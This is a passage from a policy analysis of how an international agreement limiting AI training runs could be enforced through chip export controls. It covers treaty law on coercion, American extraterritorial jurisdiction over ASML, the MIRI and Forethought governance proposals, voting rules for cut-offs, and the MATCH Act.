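American coercion may also discourage governments that would otherwise have written the penalty into their own law. If Washington will apply its rule to ASML whatever The Hague decides, Dutch ratification changes only who takes the blame at home. Hurd makes the general point that each use of coercion draws on a limited stock of goodwill and makes the target less likely to comply without coercion next time. The American exclusion list partly preserves governments' reason to legislate, but only for as long as Washington keeps the list.

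### Treaty law on coercion and outsiders

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for making treaties and getting out of them. It entered into force in January 1980, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), and United Nations treaty records list 118 parties. The United States signed it in April 1970, according to a letter in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but is not a party because the Senate has never approved ratification. American officials nonetheless treat much of the convention as customary law, which binds states that are not parties.

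#### A state that never ratifies

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. If the Netherlands stayed out of the AI agreement, the Dutch government would not breach it by letting ASML sell a chipmaking machine to a violator.

Article 34 does not prevent the American order, however, because BIS would be acting under the Export Control Reform Act and would not need authority from the agreement. But the agreement also gives the order no legal support, so whether Washington may stop a Dutch sale would be the same legal question if the agreement did not exist.

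#### A state that ratifies under threat

Two articles deal with coercion, and AALCO, an intergovernmental body of Asian and African states concerned with international law, has published their wording.

Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats "directed against him". This is usually read to mean threats against the negotiator personally, such as blackmail or a threat to their family. A threat to the country's chip supply does not fit that reading, though a threat to freeze the negotiator's own bank account might.

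Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of UN Charter principles. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly developing states proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that the phrase was too vague and would let states escape treaties they had come to dislike. Bargaining always involves some pressure, and a poor country could claim that almost any trade deal resulted from it. The sponsors did not press their amendment to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration instead.

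The declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to the General Assembly, condemns "the threat or use of pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" to coerce another state over the conclusion of a treaty, in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. It is part of the conference's Final Act, not the convention, and provides no remedy.

A state that ratified the AI agreement to keep its chip supply would therefore be bound like any other party. It could cite the declaration to criticize the agreement, but it could not use Article 52 to escape its obligations.

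A state pressured into the agreement by a threat to withhold chips would struggle to show that the threat was unlawful. A 1970 United Nations General Assembly resolution recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence or territorial integrity. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries. If a general embargo did not violate that rule, a refusal to sell one class of chips probably would not either.

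Most of this part of the case fails as a matter of law. Critics can still say that legally valid consent is not the same as free consent, and a later government that wanted to leave the agreement would certainly make the same argument.

### Jurisdiction based on American technology

The United States may decide what its own companies export. An order to a foreign company raises a harder legal question.

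The case for American jurisdiction often starts with the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule that forbade the prosecution. In a passage that Franck quotes, it held that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". On this reading, BIS may regulate a foreign sale unless its opponents can point to a rule that forbids it from doing so.

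Defenders can add three arguments:

- **Conditions of access.** A company that buys American parts or software knows that export rules come with them, and it can design around them if it objects.
- **Security.** International law lets a state act against some conduct abroad that threatens its own security. If a forbidden training run endangers everyone, it endangers Americans.
- **Place of punishment.** BIS need not send anyone to the Netherlands. It can tell American suppliers to stop dealing with the company, which is a decision about American businesses on American soil.

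Critics can quote the same judgment. Just before the sentence about restrictions, the court stated that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. The usual grounds for jurisdiction are territory, nationality, effects inside the country and threats to its security. Technology has no nationality, so using an American machine to make a chip does not keep the chip under American authority permanently.

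In 1982, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company refused to deliver geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union because Washington had forbidden it. The French buyer sued in The Hague and won. The judge treated the subsidiary as Dutch and found no effect inside the United States direct enough to justify applying American law. By that reasoning, jurisdiction based on American technology looks weaker still, because an American chip in a control panel is a looser link than American ownership. But the 1982 ban was meant to press the Soviet Union over foreign policy, and an order to prevent a dangerous training run would be easier to justify on security grounds.

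The technology argument is also hard to limit to one country. TSMC prints Nvidia's processors with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. If a state has jurisdiction over anything made with its technology, the Netherlands could require a Dutch licence before Nvidia sold a processor to a customer in Texas. Few American lawyers would accept that, and a principle that only one state may use is hard to defend as law.

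No international court has ruled on the foreign direct product rule, and a ruling is unlikely. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction while the Nicaragua case was under way, so a challenger would need another treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. In practice, companies comply mainly because the United States threatens to cut them off from American suppliers, and that threat has the firmest legal basis. The claim that the United States can require licenses for foreign sales is more doubtful, and it is the one allied governments resent.

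### An enforcer outside its own penalty

If an American company exceeded the training limit in a data centre in Texas, BIS would have no foreign sale to block. Critics can draw on Franck's idea of coherence, which requires officials to treat like cases alike and to explain any exceptions by a general principle. Franck borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that even if he thought strict liability for accidents wrong, he would rather apply it to makers of both cars and washing machines than to only one, because a consistent rule would seem fairer to him than an arbitrary mixture.

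A rule can have coherent exceptions. World trade rules, for example, normally forbid members to favour some trading partners over others, but they allow preferences for developing countries, for reasons that anyone can state and apply. A comparable reason for exempting the United States from a chip penalty is hard to find. The United States escapes the penalty because it controls the supply, which does not justify the exemption.

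Technology does not make the exemption unavoidable either. Taiwan manufactures the processors that American AI companies use, and South Korea makes much of their memory. Those governments could cut off an American violator if the agreement gave them the task, but the override design gives it to BIS alone.

Defenders could answer that the agreement would bind the United States by other means, such as inspections and a domestic law that American courts enforce. Franck gives an example of a clear rule restraining a powerful state. When Nicaragua sued over the mining of its harbours, the United States could have ended the case by declaring the matter "domestic", because it had reserved the right to decide that for itself. Its lawyers never tried, since no one could seriously call mining another country's harbours a domestic matter. A numerical training limit might be just as hard to explain away.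 But the example only partly supports the defenders, because the United States lost the case and disregarded the judgment.

BIS is accountable only within the United States, to the president, Congress and the courts. Buchanan and Keohane find the same defect in the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. They want outsiders to be able to see the reasons for a decision and contest the standards behind it, and they suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure of national administrative law. BIS does not have to use that procedure for export controls.

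This step in the critics' argument is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on foreign opinion or disputed law, and it would hold even if every American decision were correct.

### When distrust of the enforcer spreads

Outsiders who resent BIS might still support the agreement. Thomas (2013) blames much of the confusion in debates about legitimacy on a failure to separate its object, subject and basis, which are roughly what people are judging, who is judging and on what grounds. Critics therefore need to show that resentment of BIS carries over to the agreement.

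Franck's account of symbols gives this case some support. He describes how UN peacekeepers, lightly armed and often outnumbered, restrain much stronger forces because their emblems stand for the world's interest in the truce. Their authority shrinks when they become a party to the fighting. A chip cut-off announced by the agreement's own secretariat might carry some of the same authority. If Washington announced it, the cut-off would come from a leading competitor in AI, and China already objects to American chip controls.

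Coicaud's *The Law and Politics of International Legitimacy* reports a widespread feeling outside the West that international law, despite its progress since decolonisation, still serves Western interests first. American enforcement of an AI agreement would fit this existing belief, so many people would view it with suspicion.

But American enforcement does not necessarily make the agreement an American tool. Nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite complaints about nuclear inequality. Hurd argues that many relations of authority that people now accept, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, began in coercion. Power that starts as force can become legitimate once people internalize its rules.

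Hurd also discusses ways to look for legitimacy that could apply here, although he considers none conclusive. One is to see whether other centres of power defend an institution under attack. If Brazil, India or Indonesia publicly supported a particular cut-off, outsiders would have a reason to think it served more than American interests. Another is to examine the excuses rule-breakers give. A violator that insists it stayed under the training limit, rather than dismissing the limit as an American invention, is treating it as valid.

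### Who joins, and who complies only while watched

The critics' last step combines a prediction about joining with one about complying. A simple condition captures the first. A state joins if:

*benefits of membership + cut-off avoided > cost of the limits + cost of being seen to submit*

The benefits of joining include safety from other states' AI programmes and a voice in the rules. A state that joins also avoids the losses it would suffer if it were cut off from chips. In return, the limits require it to give up commercial and military advantage. Yielding to American pressure can also lose a government votes at home and standing abroad, and it risks inviting further demands.

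An American threat to punish states that stay out of the agreement gives them a stronger reason to join, which is why defenders of the threat expect it to bring states in. But it also gives them a reason to refuse, because ratifying under threat can look like giving in to Washington, even for a government that admired the agreement a year earlier.

#### Example: three states consider the agreement

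The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Without a threat, the second and fourth terms are zero.

| State | Benefits of membership | Cost of the limits | Without a threat | Cut-off avoided | Cost of being seen to submit | With a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chip importer with a growing AI industry | 20 | 30 | Stays out | 40 | 10 | Joins (60 against 40) |
| Light chip importer with an anti-American public | 20 | 15 | Joins | 10 | 20 | Stays out (30 against 35) |
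| Leading AI power with its own chip factories | 30 | 60 | Stays out | 25 | 30 | Stays out (55 against 90) |

The threat gets the heavy importer to join but drives away the light importer, which would otherwise have joined willingly. It also moves the leading AI power further from joining, from 30 units short to 35. Whether coercion helps depends on whether it does more to make refusing unattractive or to make joining unattractive, and that differs from state to state.

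The light importer would join under the same threat if it lost less than 15 by being seen to submit. Its decision therefore depends on how the threat looks, even if the penalty stays the same.

The heavy importer is also less secure as a member than the table suggests. Before the threat, it could stay out and lose nothing. Now it loses 20 units as a member and would lose 40 by leaving. Hurd separates coercion from self-interest on this basis, since coercion leaves its target worse off than before, even if giving in is then the sensible choice. If another supplier appeared and the loss from a cut-off fell below 20, this state would want to leave.

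The heavy importer also needs assurance that Washington will not cut it off after it joins. If it thinks there is an even chance of a cutoff, membership saves it only 20 of the 40 units, both sides of the condition equal 40, and it has no reason to join.

#### Compliance after joining

Hurd expects that where coercion is the main reason to obey, the enforcer will spend heavily on surveillance and compliance will be low when it isn't looking. Franck cites Tom Tyler's research on why Americans obey the law, which found that people who thought an authority had the right to give orders felt bound to obey whether or not they risked punishment. Tyler studied individuals, not states, but his findings could still apply to the officials and engineers who act for a state.

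How much unwilling compliance matters depends on the task. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running, so even an unwilling toolmaker does nearly everything the agreement needs if it stops shipping to a violator. Finding the shell companies behind a smuggling route or reporting a suspicious data centre takes initiative, and an official who resents the rule can do the minimum without breaking it. Hurd notes that coercion is poorly suited to tasks like these because they require some enthusiasm. The prediction that states will comply only while watched is therefore weak for large machines, but stronger for small consignments of chips and secret training runs.

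### Can good results justify a coercive start?

Defenders can reply that preventing a catastrophe would justify the agreement, and that people have to survive before they can complain about how it came about. This reply could make much of the objection to American coercion irrelevant.

Some theorists of legitimacy would partly agree with them. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, without being democratic or the product of free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of their tests and still count as legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. They mean cases where no feasible alternative exists, the outcome without the institution would be "sufficiently grim", and the institution has the means and the will to correct its fault.

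Suppose a violator is weeks from completing a data centre for a forbidden training run, and an allied government cannot act because it has just lost an election. Washington blocks the last shipment of chips for three months and promises to lift the order once the new parliament has voted. Such an order could plausibly meet all three conditions. A permanent American order to ASML would have trouble meeting the first, because the Dutch government already licenses ASML's machines itself, and it would fail the third unless Washington had committed to handing over control. The reply from results works best for temporary action in an emergency, but the override design is a standing arrangement.

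The argument that the danger of AI justifies American enforcement also requires the United States to keep within the limit. A catastrophe that began in an American laboratory would be as bad as one that began elsewhere, so the United States could not use the danger to justify enforcement if it exceeded the limit itself. Governments that doubt the danger, or doubt that Washington is acting because of it, will not accept the agreement merely because the argument is sound.

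Most importantly, anyone who judges the agreement by its results has to count participation as one of them. In the example, the agreement gained a state with a growing AI industry because of the threat and lost one with few advanced chips, which is a good trade if only preventing dangerous training matters. But the threat also made the leading AI power, whose training runs the agreement most needs to limit, slightly less likely to join, and that state remains outside.

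## The case for keeping the leverage and sharing control of it

The Dutch government keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China under its own law, so if it objected to an American order covering the same machines, it could hardly be objecting to the cut-off itself. A third position in the dispute builds on this point. Its supporters agree with defenders of American enforcement that an AI agreement needs the threat of a cut-off, but they also agree with the critics that one government shouldn't decide when to carry it out.

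In a cut-off, someone has to decide whether a state broke the rules, what the penalty should be and when it should end, and governments have to make their companies apply it. In the override design, Washington makes all these decisions once the inspectors have reported. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes, an international agency would judge whether a country complied, and the participating states would withhold the chips. Two later proposals specify the voting in more detail and give votes to very different groups of states.

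### A council of two: the MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a full draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations that chips perform), a little less than some leading models of mid-2025 needed. Runs above 10²² operations would require approval. The limits would be the same for every party, including the United States.

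An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could take new decisions only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The export controls aim mainly at states outside the treaty:

- Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, because sales between them would carry a presumption of approval.
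- Non-parties would face a presumption of denial, both for chips and for the machines that make them.
- Chipmaking machines would need the council's consent even for a sale between parties. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, the parties would normally begin with trade restrictions, limits on its assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also provides for stronger measures, called Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Any party with credible evidence could take these actions alone, and the council would review them afterwards.

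Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. They think governments will want to sign once they understand the danger, that members would value security and access to AI infrastructure, and that sanctions could bring in reluctant states. This is a judgement about the two countries' influence, and they have no model of it like the one Nordhaus built for climate clubs.

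They say other states matter because, if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In a follow-up post, MIRI argues that the agreement could still work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

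The United States and China together do not control all of these, because ASML and TSMC answer to other governments. Until those governments cooperated, the council would need another way to stop the companies from supplying non-parties, most obviously the FDPR. A treaty under joint American and Chinese control might therefore begin by applying American law to Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

### American dominance or rule by two powers?

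Under the draft, China's government would have the same vote as the American one, and its inspectors would work inside American data centres. An American toolmaker would need Beijing's agreement to deliver a machine for making AI chips to a factory in Arizona. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. On paper, these terms answer much of the complaint that the United States would impose a penalty it does not face itself.

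Other countries would answer to two powers where they now answer mainly to one. Suppose the Netherlands, South Korea and Brazil all ratify:

- ASML wants to sell a lithography machine to Samsung. Washington and Beijing must both agree, though the machine comes from neither country.
- A Brazilian university wants to train a model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the ban. An American and a Chinese inspector must each approve in writing, on site.
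- The two council members decide to amend the treaty. Brazil can send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but the amendment takes effect without its vote.
- South Korea wants to leave. It must give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. That would dismantle much of its chip industry.

The last rule is the hardest to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's presumption that legitimacy depends on the continuing consent of democracies. South Korea's consent would mean little after ratification if it would lose a major industry by withdrawing. Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for wanting barriers to withdrawal, since one departure could restart the race. But the barrier is far higher for states that host chokepoints than for other states.

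They argue that the small council reflects where power lies and keeps the treaty quick to change. It could grow to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea well. Under a consensus rule, though, each new member would have a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

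Taiwan would have no vote either. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept inspections by special arrangement. That would place the world's most important chip factories under a council where Beijing, which claims Taiwan, has a veto.

### Weighted votes: the Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation, looks to allied governments to check Washington's power. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from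 other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay the United States but not block it indefinitely. The first agreement was openly temporary, and its successor, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

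Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would build AGI together, and eventually superintelligence, while agreeing not to train frontier models outside the project. This purpose is very different from MIRI's, but the voting rules could also serve an agreement that only limits AI.

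The nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that supply the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later and buy a share. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would hold a total of 15 per cent. Equity would also determine votes.

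Washington could decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, including enforcement and whether an outside country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A country in good standing could buy access to the project's models and would receive a share of its profits. A country that lost that standing would be shut out of AI-related trade.

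#### Example: a vote to cut off a violator

A cut-off needs the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so the United States needs five others to agree. If the four chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) all refuse, only five founders remain and the cut-off fails, but any three of them alone are too few to block it by headcount.

The voting margin is almost as narrow. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would hold 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds they need, though that threshold would be easier to reach if companies bought shares without votes. The other members could never outvote the United States, because everyone else's shares add up to 48 per cent.

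### Can allies bargain Washington into restraint?

A Forethought paper argues that other democracies should form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, because together they would be a stronger check on American power. They could threaten to withhold lithography machines or chips, supply China, keep their citizens out of American AI projects, close their markets or build a rival programme. The paper predicts that they would insist on checks and balances because each would fear domination by the others. In return, the United States would get shared costs, foreign talent and a more secure supply chain.

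Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States keeps daily control. It concedes that many of the threats other countries could make to gain this influence look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared being left powerless. The threats also might not have to be very credible, because the demands on Washington are modest. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress that it does not expect to pursue.

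Allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, when Europe could not build a rival satellite system, because the United States now depends on ASML and TSMC. A Dutch threat to sell to China is weak if Washington can stop the sale with the foreign direct product rule. A threat to stop selling to American factories is stronger, because no American order can make ASML deliver. Carrying it out would hurt the United States, but it would also hurt ASML, which uses American parts and has American customers.

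Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could apply to join later. China is not a founder either, because the author assumes Washington would not accept it as one. The author calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

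Leaving out Taiwan also creates a practical gap, because the founders could vote to stop supplying a violator but their vote would not bind TSMC. Forethought proposes seeking commitments from such non-members. If Taiwan declined, the members would again depend on American law.

### Ways to share control, and what each costs

A government drafting an agreement could combine parts of both proposals, though each part would make enforcement slower or penalties less certain.

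#### An independent finding

An inspectorate that answers to no single government could determine whether a state had broken the limit, and its finding could trigger the cut-off automatically. Under MIRI's draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and a suspected site must open within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. At that pace, a finding might take a few weeks if nobody obstructed the process. The drafters could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, so that a state would gain nothing by stalling.

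A penalty becomes less certain if governments must also vote on the finding. In the earlier example, the state complied only if it expected a penalty to follow more than two-thirds of detected violations. Suppose inspectors confirm 80 per cent of them. An automatic penalty would deter the state. If governments also had to vote, and approved the penalty 80 per cent of the time, the chance of a penalty would drop to 64 per cent and the state would cheat.

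The inspectorate would have to be more independent than the one in MIRI's draft, where the council appoints its head and either member can veto its decisions.

#### Joint licensing

The chokepoint states could instead decide together whether to supply a suspected violator. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have one vote, and vote independently. Each is 80 per cent likely to support a cut-off if the evidence is strong and 30 per cent likely if it is weak. The violator would gain 40 by cheating, as before, but would have a 60 per cent chance of being detected and would lose 100 if cut off.

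| Voting rule | Cut-off if evidence is strong | Violator's expected loss | Cut-off if evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 33% | 20 | under 1% |
| Four of five | 74% | 44 | 3% |
| Three of five | 94% | 57 | 16% |
| Cut-off unless all five object | almost 100% | 60 | 83% |

In this example, every rule except unanimity deters the violator. The rule at the bottom deters violations barely more than three of five does, and it would punish many states on poor evidence, which weakens assurance. Four of five does reasonably well on both deterrence and assurance. Real votes would not be independent, but a rule between giving every voter a veto and giving no one a veto looks feasible.

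The result depends on outvoted governments obeying the vote. If four states support a cut-off and the Netherlands does not, ASML must still stop shipping. The Dutch parliament therefore has to agree in advance to accept decisions it may dislike.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the lists of controlled chips and the classes of permitted buyers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export control group, similarly has shared lists that each member applies through its own law. This kind of arrangement is easier to accept, but a member that hesitates can delay its part of the cut-off.

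Chips themselves could also enforce a joint decision. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that need approval from several governments to keep a chip running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) goes further and includes a design in which chips accept updates to their controls only if several international parties have approved them, so that no government could secretly change the rules.

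The main drawback is the time this would take. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that would withstand a capable state, and the chips already in use would need retrofitting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", and warns that chip manufacturing will not stay concentrated enough to support them indefinitely.

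#### The same penalty for American companies

The agreement could require Taiwan and South Korea to stop supplying an American developer that exceeded the limit, just as they would a foreign one. Congress would also have to ban domestic sales to the developer. As another safeguard, Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for all of them, in case the US government tried to take control.

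Equal treatment would not delay a penalty against anyone else, but it would make American participation less certain. The Senate, which has not approved even the Vienna Convention, would have to let foreign governments cut off an American company's chip supply.

#### Appeal and guaranteed restoration

A state that complies needs to know it can get its supply back after a mistake. An agreement could let the state appeal to an independent panel and require members to resume sales once inspectors certified that it was within the limits. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for Protective Actions. The acting state must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended.

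Restoring supply after a mistaken cut-off can strengthen deterrence. In an earlier example, a state with a 20 per cent risk of a cut-off even if it complied chose to cheat, because cheating gained it 40 and added only 34 to its expected loss. Suppose an appeal restored supply quickly, reducing the loss from a mistaken cut-off from 100 to 25. Complying would then carry an expected loss of 5, against 54 for cheating. The difference of 49 exceeds the gain of 40, so the state would comply.

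The cut-off would have to stay in force during the appeal, or a violator could use the delay to stockpile. An innocent state would therefore lose some months of supply. Controls inside chips might shorten the wait. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let buyers prove they were complying with licence conditions, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

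#### Benefits for members

Both proposals reward members. Under MIRI's draft, members may own large numbers of AI chips if inspectors can monitor them, while non-parties may not. Under Forethought's plan, members may buy frontier chips and share in the profits. Even non-members in good standing receive a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

Whether a state sees an offer of chips as a benefit or a threat depends on what it already has. China cannot freely buy the best American chips now, so access would be a gain. A country that can buy them freely today would see the same offer as a threat to take something away, which is Hurd's test for coercion. Offering benefits sacrifices little speed, but it reduces certainty in another way, because a member that stockpiles chips would be better prepared to break out later. That is why MIRI's draft is stricter about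 machines than about chips.

#### An expiry date for unilateral powers

The United States could act alone at first and give up that power as allies passed their own laws. For example, it would stop using the FDPR to enforce the agreement against Dutch companies once the Dutch parliament had ratified the agreement and written the penalty into Dutch law. Pressure from one country can lead to common rules, as when an American tax-reporting law became the basis for a standard that many governments share. Intelsat is a closer precedent for the timetable, because the United States agreed to a smaller vote later in exchange for a quick start.

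Washington accepted that bargain partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought warns that Washington may be less willing to accept a similar one if its lead in AI is growing. The promise would also need to be in a statute, so that BIS could not withdraw it.

Expiry by ratification protects deterrence better than a fixed date, which a violator could wait out. But it lets each ally decide when American power over its companies ends, so Washington would want to define in advance what counts as an adequate national law. If Washington could reject any law it disliked, the expiry provision would mean very little.

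### Vetoes inside, American power outside

Defenders of American enforcement can object that shared control brings back the vetoes the override was meant to remove. This objection applies to the most important decisions in MIRI's draft. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A finding of violation would apparently need consensus too, because the draft requires it for every "proactive" decision.

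Scher and colleagues get round the veto by letting any party take Protective Actions alone. If China broke the limit and blocked the council, the United States could still act, and China could do the same if the United States broke it. But this leaves disputes between the two strongest members to unilateral pressure, possibly including military force. The council would review the action afterwards, and the state that took it would probably have a vote.

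Forethought's plan has a similar gap. The other members could not outvote the United States on a penalty against it, so they would have to use their kill switches or withhold supplies. Shared control works better when the accused is a country other than the United States or China, since the chokepoint states can then agree to a majority vote.

Critics can object that the United States can always act outside the procedure. Congress can repeal an expiry date, and BIS can issue a new order the day after losing a vote. Allies could respond by refusing to sell machines to American chip factories, which would punish the United States without helping the violator. Dropping their own controls instead would weaken the agreement they were trying to protect.

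The United States' power to act outside the agreement helps deterrence in one way: a violator that had won over several voting governments would still have to fear a US cut-off. But it also weakens the vote, because allies who expect the United States to impose a cut-off whatever they decide are only being consulted.

A compromise would be to let Washington order an emergency cut-off that lapses after thirty days unless enough chokepoint states confirm it. If those states voted against the cut-off, Washington would have to lift it even though American law still allowed it. MIRI's draft gives its technical director a similar power to tighten limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk.

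## Whether allies comply or resist when the United States overrides them

The United States has already overridden the Netherlands on chipmaking machines. In October 2023 it restricted two ASML models that Dutch law still allowed the company to sell, and within a year the Dutch government had put both on its own control list. In November 2026, while Congress was considering a much broader bill, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Both defenders and critics of American enforcement can cite the Dutch case.

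### Dutch and Japanese controls up to 2024

American pressure worked on the Dutch even before American law covered ASML's EUV machines. During Donald Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered one. It had too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, cites this case to show how much a president can get by negotiating.

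In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of American machines for making them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips without a licence. No ally had agreed to match these rules, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling machines that their American competitors could not. The United States then spent several months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but did not publish its terms.

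Japan and the Netherlands both acted through their own laws. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its licensing list in July 2023, without naming China as the target. Dutch licence requirements for ASML's more advanced DUV machines took effect that September.

The Dutch list left out two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States began restricting them, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked their government what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from both governments, according to the Reuters reporting in tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. In September 2024 the Dutch government required its own licence for both models and copied the relevant American wording.

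The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said the decision was "for our safety". China's commerce ministry attributed it to American coercion, according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*. Both may be right, since a government can come to share a security concern that another government first pressed on it.

The American override gave the Dutch a reason to legislate, because the American rules let Washington stop requiring its own licenses once the Dutch controlled the same machines. ASML then needed licenses only from the Dutch again. Critics of American enforcement worry that allies will stop legislating if Washington acts regardless, but that did not happen here. The December 2024 exclusion list likewise left the licensing of Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to their own governments.

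### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put a deadline on this kind of persuasion. Members of Congress introduced it in April 2026, and every version has the same basic sequence:

1. BIS and the State Department list the chipmaking machines and parts that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot yet produce in quantity and to a competitive standard. They also identify the factories to restrict.
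2. They ask each ally that makes such machines to stop exporting them to those countries, and to restrict both sales to the listed factories and servicing there.
3. If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department applies American controls to its exports, using definitions that follow the logic of the FDPR.
4. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the American ones can end. If it then weakens its controls, the Commerce Department must bring the American ones back within 60 days of finding that it has.

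The countrywide ban has an exception for existing factories in China that belong to companies from elsewhere, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

The versions differ mainly in how much choice they leave to American officials. The table compares the House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the House's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

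| | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced | House, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-off extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | An ally has not adopted the controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | An ally has not adopted the controls |
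| Licences to service machines in listed factories | Refused | Refused | Normally refused |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The Senate bill would require officials to certify for each country that they had exhausted diplomacy, that it had failed, and that more delay would "materially undermine" American national security. An official who thought talks with The Hague were going well could not honestly certify this. Under the House texts, officials would only report which allies had fallen short, and American controls would follow automatically. The Senate bill also describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

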